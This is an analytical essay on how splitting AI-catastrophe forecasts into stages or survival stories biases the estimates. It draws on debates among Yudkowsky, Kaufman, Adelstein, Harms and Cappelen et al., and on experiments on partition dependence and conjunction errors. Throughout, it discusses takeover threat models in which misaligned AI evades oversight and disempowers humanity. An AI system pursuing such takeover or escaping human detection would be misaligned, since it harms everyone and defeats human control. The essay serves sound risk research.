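Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people whose bodies had been frozen after death. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had multiplied some thirty probabilities to produce it, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each probability already assumed that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong, as he had said in a footnote. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had looked for other routes to revival and thought them negligible. He had also decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, so he was not a sceptic looking for a low number.

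Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and absorb what they would mean. He called this a real weakness of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. A comment under Yudkowsky's post gives an example. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody developed the technology for revival. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to consider such explanations for each of his thirty stages.

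Kaufman defended the method by pointing out that businesses use it constantly. They break a sale into steps, estimate the share of customers who complete each one, and multiply, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a shop can count how many visitors put something in the basket and how many of those go on to pay. The method's success with measured inputs has little bearing on how well it works with guesses. More relevantly, a commenter quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, as saying that the top forecasters there split questions into stages all the time. That is only one person's recollection, however, and questions about the coming year involve fewer and more familiar stages than questions about the fate of humanity.

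Kaufman also objected that Yudkowsky had too little evidence. Yudkowsky had offered two examples, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own, and the second was a prediction that nobody could yet check. Finding out whether splitting a question generally helps or hurts would take many more cases, including those in which a forecaster split the question and got it right, which critics are less likely to write about.

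### The same error in reverse

Listing several routes to an event can also push its estimated probability up. If any one route is enough, the event's probability is 100% minus the chance that every route fails. Soares noted that a person who gives each of six routes a 50% chance, assuming the others have failed, will arrive at 63 in 64, or 98%. Six routes at 20% each still give 74%, and six at 10% give 47%. Anyone can make an event look likely by thinking of more ways for it to happen and giving each a modest probability that seems reasonable.

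Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable, and give every other year the same chance. The result is a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. The forecaster never considered whether 63% was plausible, and a slightly different yearly figure, 99.9%, would have produced about 10%.

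Kaufman made a version of this mistake in his first cryonics model. He included so many categories for "other" things that might go wrong that they added up to a 75% chance of failure from causes he had not specified, and he reduced them after readers objected. He illustrates the inconsistency with a person who gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Those estimates are consistent only if neither war would ever happen without the other. Otherwise, the chance of war must be higher than 50%.

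The two errors are the same error, because each stage that catastrophe requires is also a chance to escape it. Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument in positive terms, so that humanity avoids catastrophe if any of the premises fails. He wrote this version because people may think it virtuous to assign low probabilities to any claim they are shown, and he wanted to see whether the wording mattered. Soares replied that the rewording did not address the number of stages, because the same middling probabilities that make it look improbable that all six requirements will be met make it look almost certain that at least one of six escapes will happen. He suggested comparing the model with one in which survival also requires several things to go right.

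A pessimist cannot justify a high probability of catastrophe merely by listing a dozen ways AI could cause one, just as Silver could not justify a low probability by counting stages.

### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and offered his own five-stage estimate. He framed each stage as something that might prevent the disaster if all the earlier ones had failed to. Harms reports the stages and numbers in his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

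| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe by default | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods, and developers use them | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| The systems alarm people, who shut them down and ban them | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
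| The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Adelstein thought 2.6% was an insane risk to run and urged his readers to work on the problem. But he treated the number of controversial steps as a reason to doubt the book's near-certainty. He observed that even if things had a 90% chance of going wrong at each of five stages, they would go wrong at all five only 59% of the time.

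Adelstein also anticipated the objection. He agreed that a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable with enough stages and some false modesty about each, but said that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true. At each stage, he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's. Once Trump had survived three stages, he was very likely to survive the rest, but Adelstein thought a world with misaligned AI and no early warnings still had a fair chance of avoiding catastrophe.

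Harms replied that calling the estimates conditional does not make them so, and found several places where they were not. The clearest example involves the second and third stages. Adelstein called ordinary training RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. The third stage assumes that this training has failed. Yet Adelstein gave that stage a 70% chance of success partly because, he said, developers could direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and train it in many environments so that its friendliness carries over. He had already used that evidence at the second stage to argue that ordinary training would work.

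A commenter pointed out that Adelstein had probably used "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted this and admitted that he should have checked. The correction somewhat weakens his criticism of the second stage, because much of that criticism concerned RLHF in the narrow sense. But it also increases the overlap between the second and third stages. If the second stage covers everything developers already do, its failure rules out more of the hopes that the third stage depends on.

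Harms suggested merging the two stages. A 30% chance of failure followed by another 30% is a 9% chance that both fail, so Adelstein was in effect 91% confident that somebody would solve alignment one way or another. Merging the stages does not by itself change his total of 2.6%, but it makes explicit a claim that he had never stated as a whole and might not want to defend. If he would have said 75% when asked directly, the total should be 7.2%.

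The last stage has a similar fault, though it affects the total less. Adelstein thought the AI might be unable to win partly because it might have to run experiments it could not hide. Harms objected that this stage applies only if people have already either failed to notice the danger or failed to stop it. Removing the stage would raise the total only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

Harms is less convincing about the shutdown. He lists five things that would all have to go right: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. Using Adelstein's own method, he multiplies five steps at 80% each to get about one in three, which makes Adelstein's 60% look absurdly high. But Harms has been criticising exactly this procedure. A world frightened enough to unite against AI is also more likely to win and to keep the ban,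 and his one in three doesn't account for that. Even if one accepts his figure, Adelstein's total rises only to 4.3%.

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, put the general charge to Adelstein in person in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). In a comment under Harms's post, Shapira said he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy during the debate but, unlike Harms, had not managed to pin down what was wrong with the stages. This is the usual difficulty with the general charge. Adelstein could correctly reply that he had multiplied conditional probabilities and that some events really are unlikely because they require many things to happen. Another commenter made the same point with an example close to Carlsmith's, that you are still unlikely to both win the lottery and be struck by lightning.

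Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might never build superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. On Adelstein's numbers, the chance of catastrophe if people build it is 2.9% (2.6% divided by 90%). Harms thinks that anyone who puts this below 5% is either overconfident or uninformed. The two-stage version makes that disagreement much easier to see, but it can also bias the estimate. Answering 50% to every question gives 25% with two questions and 3% with five, so the shorter list is misleading for an event that really is very improbable.

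The argument that many stages make an estimate too low therefore fails as a general rule, but it succeeds against a particular estimate when a critic can point to a stage whose probability ignores what the earlier ones imply, as Yudkowsky did with Silver's fifth and sixth stages and Harms did with Adelstein's third. Where a critic can't, a long list is still a good reason to ask the forecaster to merge some stages and estimate again. If the two totals disagree, at least one of them is wrong, although the disagreement does not show which. It would take experiments to find out whether most people's totals fall as the list gets longer, and Soares's trial, which he ran only on himself, is barely a start.

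## Experiments on how splitting an event changes its judged probability

Psychologists have studied how people judge split events since the 1970s, using examples such as marbles in a bag and cars that won't start. The direction of the effect depends on whether the event is split into alternatives or requirements. A flat battery and an empty tank are alternatives because either is enough to stop a car, while Carlsmith's six premises are requirements because the catastrophe he describes needs all of them. Both kinds of split matter to a multistage estimate, since a single stage can usually happen in several ways, as Garfinkel noted of the trillion dollars of damage.

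### Causes left off the list

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Engineers use these diagrams to trace a failure back to its possible causes. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by starting failure belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

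Anyone who noticed the gap should have assigned the missing delays to "all other problems". The table compares what that branch received with what it should have received, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Who judged | Branches missing | Should have received | Received | Share of the missing probability that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
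| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Most of the probability of the omitted causes went to the causes still shown. In the first group, the battery's share was 43%, compared with 26% among students who saw the full tree. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. In the data, the mechanics were slightly more sensitive than that description implies, but only 13 of them saw the full tree, so the difference could easily be chance.

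A follow-up study found that people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower probability that a car would fail to start from any cause. This finding is directly relevant to Carlsmith's allowance of "maybe" a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his premises, because he was estimating "all other problems" after working for a long time on one particular route to catastrophe.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general explanation. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it, and the judged probability depends on the balance of support:

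P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Naming the parts of A increases its support and so raises its judged probability, while naming the parts of B lowers A's judged probability. The effect was large in the car experiment. Students in the second row of the table, who saw the battery, the fuel system, the engine and every unlisted cause only as "all other problems", gave that set of causes 23%. Students who saw the first three by name gave the same set 61%. By the formula, naming those three multiplied the support for the whole set by more than five.

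The wording of a stage could therefore change the probability people assign to it. One questionnaire might describe disempowerment by listing ways an AI system could gain control, such as hacking, persuasion and new weapons. Another might list ways people could prevent this, as Aschenbrenner did when he mentioned seizing shipments of chips and bombing data centres. Support theory predicts that people would give disempowerment a higher probability on the first questionnaire, even though both ask about the same event.

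### The pull towards equal shares

People may also assign too little probability to "all other problems" because they start from equal shares. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) propose that people typically begin by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little. The starting point is about 14% each with seven categories and 25% with four, whatever the categories contain. Fox and Clemen call this bias partition dependence because the judged probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. In five studies, they found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

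Rewording a question may be enough to change how many categories people have in mind. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no. "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven, so people's estimates for Sunday start at one in seven instead of one in two. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested wordings like these in 2003. In one of their studies, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job applicant's chance of success. The median answer was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% when the wording suggested a field of candidates.

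In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans, after submitting their plan for review before collecting data. They found the effect again in the questions about the weather and the job applicant, among others, but it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent support for it in a question about business or in a choice between bets. The effect is probably real, but its strength may vary between questions.

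Each stage of a multistage estimate is a yes-or-no question, so its judged probability is pulled towards 50%. This gives some experimental support to Soares's argument that people who try to look reasonable at each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. However, only 19% of people given the yes-or-no wording in the first 2003 study answered exactly one half. The pull also raises any stage probability that should be below 50%, which Soares's argument leaves out.

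Suppose that every probability Carlsmith gave had moved a tenth of the way from his real belief towards 50%. If the pull was equal at every stage, a tenth is the most it could have been, because a stronger pull would mean that his real belief behind the 95% for the last stage was above 100%. Undoing the pull raises four of his stage probabilities but lowers the two at 40% to about 39%, so his total rises only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

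The same correction would reduce the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment to zero, which would make their total zero too. This takes the formula too literally, but correcting for partition dependence would still raise confident pessimists' estimates and lower confident sceptics', widening the gap between them.

### Judging a whole chain at once

When people judge a series of events as a whole, they tend to overestimate the probability that all of them will happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between bets, some on a single event and others on a series of events. One bet paid out if a person drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if the person drew red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although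 its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or about 48%, compared with 50% for the first.

They made the reverse mistake when judging the chance that at least one of several events would happen. With seven draws from a bag of 10% red marbles, the chance of drawing red at least once is 52%, yet most people preferred the 50% bet. The usual explanation is that people anchor on the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little. However, these choices don't show how large the error was, because someone who thought seven red draws from the 90% bag had a 51% chance would have made the same choice as someone who thought they had an 85% chance.

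These results are some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that listing stages makes an event look too improbable. If people overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, the product of the stages can be lower than their overall estimate because the overall estimate is too high. Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and the superforecasters all gave overall figures higher than the product of their stage probabilities. Anchoring on the stages or setting the stage probabilities too low would each produce gaps in this direction, so we can't tell from the gaps which explanation is right.

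Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found a more blatant error in forecasts of real events. The conjunction fallacy is judging two events to be more probable together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

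The second event requires everything the first does and more, so its probability should have been lower, but it was judged more than three times as likely. Students made a similar mistake about a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put its chance at 2.2%, but at 3.1% when the question specified that an earthquake in California would cause it.

An apparent causal link between two events seems to explain much of the tendency to judge both together more probable than one alone. In another question, students were told about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the mistake. A story about AI in which each stage helps to explain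 the next has the same kind of appeal, which is a reason to distrust an overall impression of its probability formed by reading it.

The forecasters' inconsistency could mean that 0.14% was too low rather than that 0.47% was too high. The people who saw only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion that could cause it, as support theory would predict. The conjunction fallacy is therefore weaker evidence that people overestimate chains than the marble bets are, because only the bets have a correct answer.

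People make similar errors about events that can happen only once. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012) reports that participants estimating the chance of two such events both happening tended to "split the difference" between their separate probabilities. Someone who gives one event a 70% chance and another 30% would estimate the chance of both at around 50%, even though it can't exceed the 30% chance of the less likely event.

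### Whether splitting makes an estimate more accurate

None of these experiments had people forecast the same future events both whole and in stages to test which forecasts turned out more accurate. They do identify separate errors that splitting an event can remove or introduce.

| Source of error | Effect on an overall judgement | Effect on a product of stages |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the parts of a chain | Raises it | None, because arithmetic combines the stages |
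| A persuasive causal story | Raises it | Can raise a stage that seems to follow naturally from the one before |
| The pull towards 50% | Raises it if the right answer is below 50% | Lowers it if most stages belong above 50%, raises it if most belong below |
| Naming ways that a stage could happen | Raises it if the person has them in mind | Raises it |
| Naming ways to prevent a stage | Lowers it if the person has them in mind | Lowers it |
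| Forgetting routes that aren't on the list | Lowers it | Lowers it |

Splitting helps when the stage probabilities are right, as in the marble bets, because multiplying them gives the exact answer and intuition doesn't. Some evidence also suggests that people reason better when they see how the events are related. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't be more likely. Another group read an argument making this point and one for the wrong choice, and 76% picked the correct argument. But a similar explanation worked much less well for a question about a woman's job and political activities.

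The main difficulty with AI is estimating the probability of each stage. Writing 80% instead of 90% at all six stages roughly halves the product, and an overall judgement would have to be twice the right answer to be proportionally as wrong. The forecasters in Istanbul were inconsistent by more than a factor of two, so either the stage estimates or the overall judgement could have the larger error.

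Raising every stage probability to compensate for the multiple-stage fallacy can make the estimates overconfident. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 95% confidence, but people who gave those odds were right only 72% of the time. Six stages multiply to 74% if each is 95%, but to 14% if each is 72%. People who first heard a lecture on probability and calibration were right 81% of the time at the same odds, which still gives only 28% over six stages. A quiz about causes of death is a poor guide to how overconfident Soares was when he gave 95% to several parts of the argument, but it does show that a stage probability near 100% needs support beyond the person's feeling of certainty.

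### From marbles to unprecedented events

The marble bets are the clearest evidence about how people judge chains of events, but they differ from an AI forecast in two ways. The experimenter tells participants the probability of each draw, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers supplied their own probabilities. The draws are also independent, because the marble is put back each time. If the stages towards an AI catastrophe share causes, a person whose overall estimate is higher than the result of multiplying the stages' probabilities as if they were independent may have noticed a real connection between them.

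Partition dependence probably carries over better, because it is strongest where people know least. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a model that might explain this, in which people combine a limited number of mental samples with a starting assumption that all options are equally likely. Someone with little knowledge has fewer samples, so the starting assumption counts for more. Forecasters considering whether a trillion-dollar AI failure would escalate into disempowerment have no past cases to draw on, so the pull towards 50% could be strong. However, the superforecasters' median for that stage was 5%, so this pull is not inevitable.

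Someone whose judgments break the rules of probability can see each of a set of bets as fair even though together they guarantee a loss. This is the usual reply to people who say that breaking the rules is no error for events that can happen only once, because the rules don't apply to them. Suppose someone thinks that two events have a 50% chance of both happening, but that the second has only a 30% chance of happening at all. By those figures, it is fair to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if both happen, and to sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the second happens. The person starts 20 cents down. If both events happen, the two $1 payments cancel out, and if only the second happens, the person owes another dollar. If the second doesn't happen, neither ticket pays, so the person loses at least 20 cents in every case.

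Researchers can therefore test forecasts of an AI catastrophe for consistency, although they have no outcomes to test them for accuracy. For example, they could randomly assign forecasters to Carlsmith's three-premise or six-premise version and ask everyone for a separate overall estimate. If multiplying the premise probabilities gave lower results in the six-premise group, but both groups gave the same overall estimates, the number of stages would be affecting the answers in the way Yudkowsky fears. The experiment would not show whether the lower results were less accurate, because the three-premise group might have been overestimating the risk.

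## Modelling survival instead of catastrophe, and the routes a model leaves out

Carlsmith's six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, so his 5.1% is a lower bound on the risk if his inputs are right. The same is true of any estimate that multiplies the probabilities of successive stages leading to catastrophe, because the product includes no risk from routes outside those stages.

An estimator can also list the ways humanity might survive and multiply the chances that each one fails. This kind of model counts every future in which all the listed ways fail as a catastrophe, although something unlisted might still have saved people. If the list is incomplete, the product overstates the risk, so it is an upper bound. A model that lists the steps to catastrophe uses the same multiplication but counts unlisted cases as safe.

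### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) model the ways humanity could survive AI. They start with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the model includes two ways for each to be false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
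- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The model covers the next few thousand years, not just the period up to 2070. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI systems govern but leave people largely free in their personal lives.

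Each story matters only if the ones before it have failed, so the chain rule gives:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that everything else has failed)

Safety researchers call this a Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when a hazard gets through every slice. Cappelen and colleagues use imaginary forecasters to show how much the estimate can vary.

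| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The percentages under the four stories are chances of success, and the probability of doom is the chance that all four fail. That probability is 6.25% for the moderate optimist, who gives each story a 50% chance of failing, and 65.6% for the pessimist, who gives each a 90% chance of failing. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance of success and arrives at a probability of doom 6,561 times lower.

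Cappelen and colleagues don't adopt any row as their own, but they do argue that the risk is at least 5%. Anyone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance must give extremely powerful systems at least a 20% chance of appearing. To keep the total risk under 5%, that person has to be more than 75% confident that either alignment or oversight will work. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong commitment. But a 50% chance for alignment, and a 50% chance for oversight if alignment fails, together give a 75% chance that one of them works. These two modest judgements can therefore bring the risk down to 5%, and slightly more hopeful ones can bring it lower.

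A better reason for listing survival stories is that optimists then have to name the story they are relying on and defend a probability for it. With a catastrophe model, they can doubt one stage after another without ever saying how they expect things to go well.

### What 50% for every item assumes

Grossi (2025) shows in *What are the odds?* that the same professed ignorance can produce very different totals, even though the moderate optimist's four answers of 50% look like the natural choice for someone with no idea.

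Grossi starts by dividing oversight into two kinds, one that uses aligned AI to monitor other AI and one that doesn't. With no reason to favour either, he gives each half of oversight's 50%. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is available, and it has a 25% chance of working. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and the total becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33% over 6.25%, but the increase is 50%.

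Next he adds a third kind of oversight, which is a ban on powerful AI as a crude way of controlling it. This kind is impossible if the cultural plateau has failed. The 50% is now split equally among three kinds, and the failures of alignment and the ban rule out two of them. Oversight's chance therefore falls to about 17%, and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

Not everyone who wrote 50% has to accept this correction. In the model, the figure for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed, so a person who had thought about it would have excluded aligned helpers before choosing a number. Grossi's figures also conflict. He assumes that aligned AI would always make oversight work, so if alignment has a 50% chance, oversight that uses aligned AI must have at least a 50% chance too, but he gives it 25%. He admits that his argument relies on the principle of indifference, the controversial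 rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another.

His other example is more damaging. The four stories may not be the only ways to survive, and the obvious fix is to add a fifth, catch-all story for any that nobody has thought of. If it also gets 50%, the probability of doom halves to 3.1%. But if the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories and each gets 50%, the probability falls to 0.39%.

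Grossi's totals range from 0.39% to 10.4%, a factor of about 27, even though each is calculated for someone who claims to know nothing that favours success or failure. When the catch-all was divided into four stories, the chance that at least one would save humanity rose from 50% to 94%, although the catch-all had supposedly included all four from the start. To keep that chance at 50%, each story would need only about a 16% chance of success.

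Giving 50% to each new way of surviving implies that each one halves the remaining risk. That is a strong claim, though someone using this rule may think they are making no claim. Here a deliberate rule produces partition dependence, which experimenters found in people's intuitive judgements.

Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and that any estimate of doom has to be conditional on it. The example supports a weaker conclusion, that the rule of assigning 50% gives no stable answer. A person might still have good reasons to think that a list is nearly complete, or that it isn't.

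### Unlisted ways to survive

In one of four other commentaries on the model in *Philosophy of AI*, Leonard Dung describes a way humanity could survive that does not fit the four stories well. Many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, some or all with goals that conflict with humanity's, and none might be able to take over because the others would stop it. There would be no plateau, no general alignment, and no people detecting and disabling AI systems. Dung compares this to how no human has yet destroyed humanity, because no single person can and it is hard to organise a large group to do it.

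Dung understands the appeal of a catch-all category but doesn't think it solves the problem. A category can include a scenario by definition even if nobody considered that scenario when choosing the category's probability. Someone who defines "oversight" to include rival AI systems, but pictured only human inspectors when writing 50%, has still left the rivals out of the estimate. The students and mechanics who judged the shortened fault trees made a similar mistake with "all other problems".

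Cappelen and colleagues replied that they would gladly add a fifth story for worlds with many AI systems. They also agreed that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that it overestimates by much. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will miss a party. The host could list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimate the chance of each. The friend might have some other reason, but the host understands parties well enough that they would be surprised by one.

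The analogy is poor because hosts have seen many people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Nobody therefore knows the usual reasons for survival. The size of the overestimate is still easy to calculate for any given guess about the unlisted routes. If they would save humanity in 10% of the cases where all four stories fail, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to 5.6%. If they would do so in half of those cases, it falls to 3.1%.

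A world with many AI systems is not obviously safer than a world with one. Cappelen and colleagues sketch a simple model in which the systems bargain over resources and the aligned ones secure a share for humanity. But the systems might fight instead, it might be easy for the misaligned ones to kill everyone despite the aligned ones, and alignment might make a system less capable and therefore weaken its bargaining position.

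Dung's main proposal is to build both kinds of model. Catastrophe stories give a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, and an estimator can add their probabilities as long as each story counts only futures in which the earlier ones don't cause a catastrophe. For example, if misaligned AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and deliberate misuse has a 3% chance of causing one if misalignment doesn't, the total is 5% + 95% × 3%, or about 7.9%. Survival stories give an upper bound, and the true probability should lie between the two.

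Comparing the two models can also show whether someone's estimates are consistent. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's 5.1% risk by 2070 and gives each of the four survival stories a 60% chance. The survival model then puts the risk over several thousand years at 2.6%, but the risk over that whole period should be at least as high as the risk by 2070. At least one set of estimates must be wrong, unless about half of the 5.1% consists of futures in which AI systems rule but leave people largely free, which the survival model doesn't count as doom.

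Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% don't establish a range for the risk, though. The moderate optimist is hypothetical, and the 6.25% covers a different period and a different set of outcomes. Both bounds also depend on their inputs, so a catastrophe model with inflated stage probabilities can give a "lower bound" far above the true risk.

### Unlisted ways to fail

Another weakness of the survival model is that humanity might not survive even if one of the listed stories comes true. Kate Vredenburgh makes this point with accumulative risks, a term she takes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A financial crisis can develop as banks become more dependent on one another and keep smaller reserves, until a shock that the system would once have absorbed brings it down. No single bank has to be powerful enough to wreck the world economy. Widespread use of fairly ordinary AI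 in government, industry and the military might weaken society in a similar way, and a technical plateau would not prevent this.

If she is right, the model's total isn't an upper bound, because it treats every plateau as safe. Cappelen and colleagues replied that a future in which weaker AI systems cause extinction over hundreds of years wouldn't qualify as a technical plateau, because systems that can do this are powerful enough by their definition. This keeps the total an upper bound, but the first story then covers fewer futures. A forecaster who gave it 50% while thinking only of superintelligence might have to lower that figure, and at 30% the moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25% to 8.75%.

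Vredenburgh also wants to count futures in which people survive with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition leaves these futures out but doubt that including them would add much. They think an AI system that took enough resources to reduce people to bare subsistence would probably have reason to take the rest.

The remaining two commentaries are about the probabilities of particular stories. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't made a strong case against alignment. Nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Someone would have to describe how the conflict leads to that. Cappelen and colleagues replied that states deter one another because they have comparable power, which may not be true of people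 and superintelligent machines, and that over thousands of years states might well cause an extinction too. The dispute matters to the total because a moderate optimist who raised the probability of alignment from 50% to 90% would cut the chance of doom from 6.25% to 1.25%.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that public anger over rapid automation could create support for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good historical example of such anger permanently ending automation in an industry. Their closest example is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country would also do little to stop AI development in another.

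### Survival as something that needs many things to go right

Any one of the four survival stories would be enough for humanity to survive. Soares thinks survival instead requires several things to all go right. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* illustrates this with a list of three things humanity would need to be alive in 2070.

| Requirement for survival | Probability |
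|---|---|
| At least 20 years to prepare | 50% |
| A fairly easy technical problem | 75% |
| A research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it | 60% |
| All three | 22.5% |

Soares chose these probabilities as the kind that someone anxious to seem reasonably uncertain might give, not as his own estimates. They imply a 77.5% chance that humanity doesn't survive, whereas Carlsmith got 5% from answers that sound equally moderate. Soares suspects that the result depends mostly on whether the author divides the path to catastrophe or the path to survival into stages.

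Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that humanity might survive even if some of the three requirements were not met. Fifteen years might be enough, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on survival, for the same reason that his own 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one requirement was missing, its overall chance would be 38%. If that chance were 40%, the total would be 53.5%. The list leaves out this chance, which has a large effect on the answer.

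A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, violet hour, made a related objection to the version in which humanity dies if any one of several things goes wrong. Anyone defending that version has to show that each failure would probably be fatal even if everything else went well, and a list of worrying possibilities doesn't show this.

Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, made a complaint similar to Soares's. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players think about how to reach a position from which they can expect to win, not just about how to avoid the next disaster. For AI, that would be a position in which nobody is likely to build and release a system that disempowers humanity. For example, the leading developers might agree to slow down and use safer systems to watch for dangerous ones. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether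 some particular system will take over, rather than whether every developer will avoid releasing one that does.

The estimated chance of survival can depend heavily on the number of developers. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and their chances were independent, the chance that all ten would avoid it would be about 35%. In practice their chances wouldn't be independent, since developers copy one another's methods and one good safety technique could protect them all. But a reader who pictures a single developer with a 90% chance is much more optimistic about survival than one who pictures ten developers with a 90% chance each.

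Carlsmith agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state in which nobody releases such systems. He thought a good future was too broad a target, because it would bring in human misuse of AI, disappointing but survivable outcomes, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

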